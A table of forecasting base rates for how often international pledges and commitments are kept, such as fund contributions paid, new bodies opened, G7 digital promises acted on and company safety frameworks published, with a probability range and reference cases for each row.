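| Meeting or report with a date and an organiser | Chance that it happens within three months of the date | 85–95% | Bletchley report, UN panel and Dialogue |
| Some visible action by a G7 government on a digital promise | Chance within a year | 95–99% | No failing mark in the scored promises |
| Signed contribution to an established fund, United States excluded | Share paid within a year of the deadline | 90–99% | Green Climate Fund and Global Fund |
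| Pledge to an established fund, United States excluded | Share paid by the deadline | 80–92% | Global Fund, about 89% |
| American pledge due after a change of government | Share paid | 0–50% | Green Climate Fund, Gavi, Global Fund |
| Money announced by a new body | Share awarded within three years | 1–45% | Loss and damage fund, Current AI, Pandemic Fund |
| Investment package from several countries and banks | Share allocated or approved after three years | 5–40% | Vietnam, Indonesia and South Africa partnerships |
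| Proposed fund with no donors | Chance of reaching its target within three years | 1–3% | Digital Solidarity Fund, forecast above |
| New body with an adopted treaty | Chance that it opens | 30–80% | 5 of 9 African Union bodies |
| Company promise to publish a document by a date | Chance that a given company does so | 50–65% | Seoul safety frameworks |
| Training places that the giver pays for and runs | Chance that the giver reports the full number | 85–95% | Climate Technology Centre and Network |
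| Technology project in poor or remote places | Chance that it achieves its aim | 25–40% | World Bank projects, Johannesburg partnerships |
| Technology whose owner has not agreed to share it | Chance of transfer within three years | 1–5% | COVID-19 technology pool |
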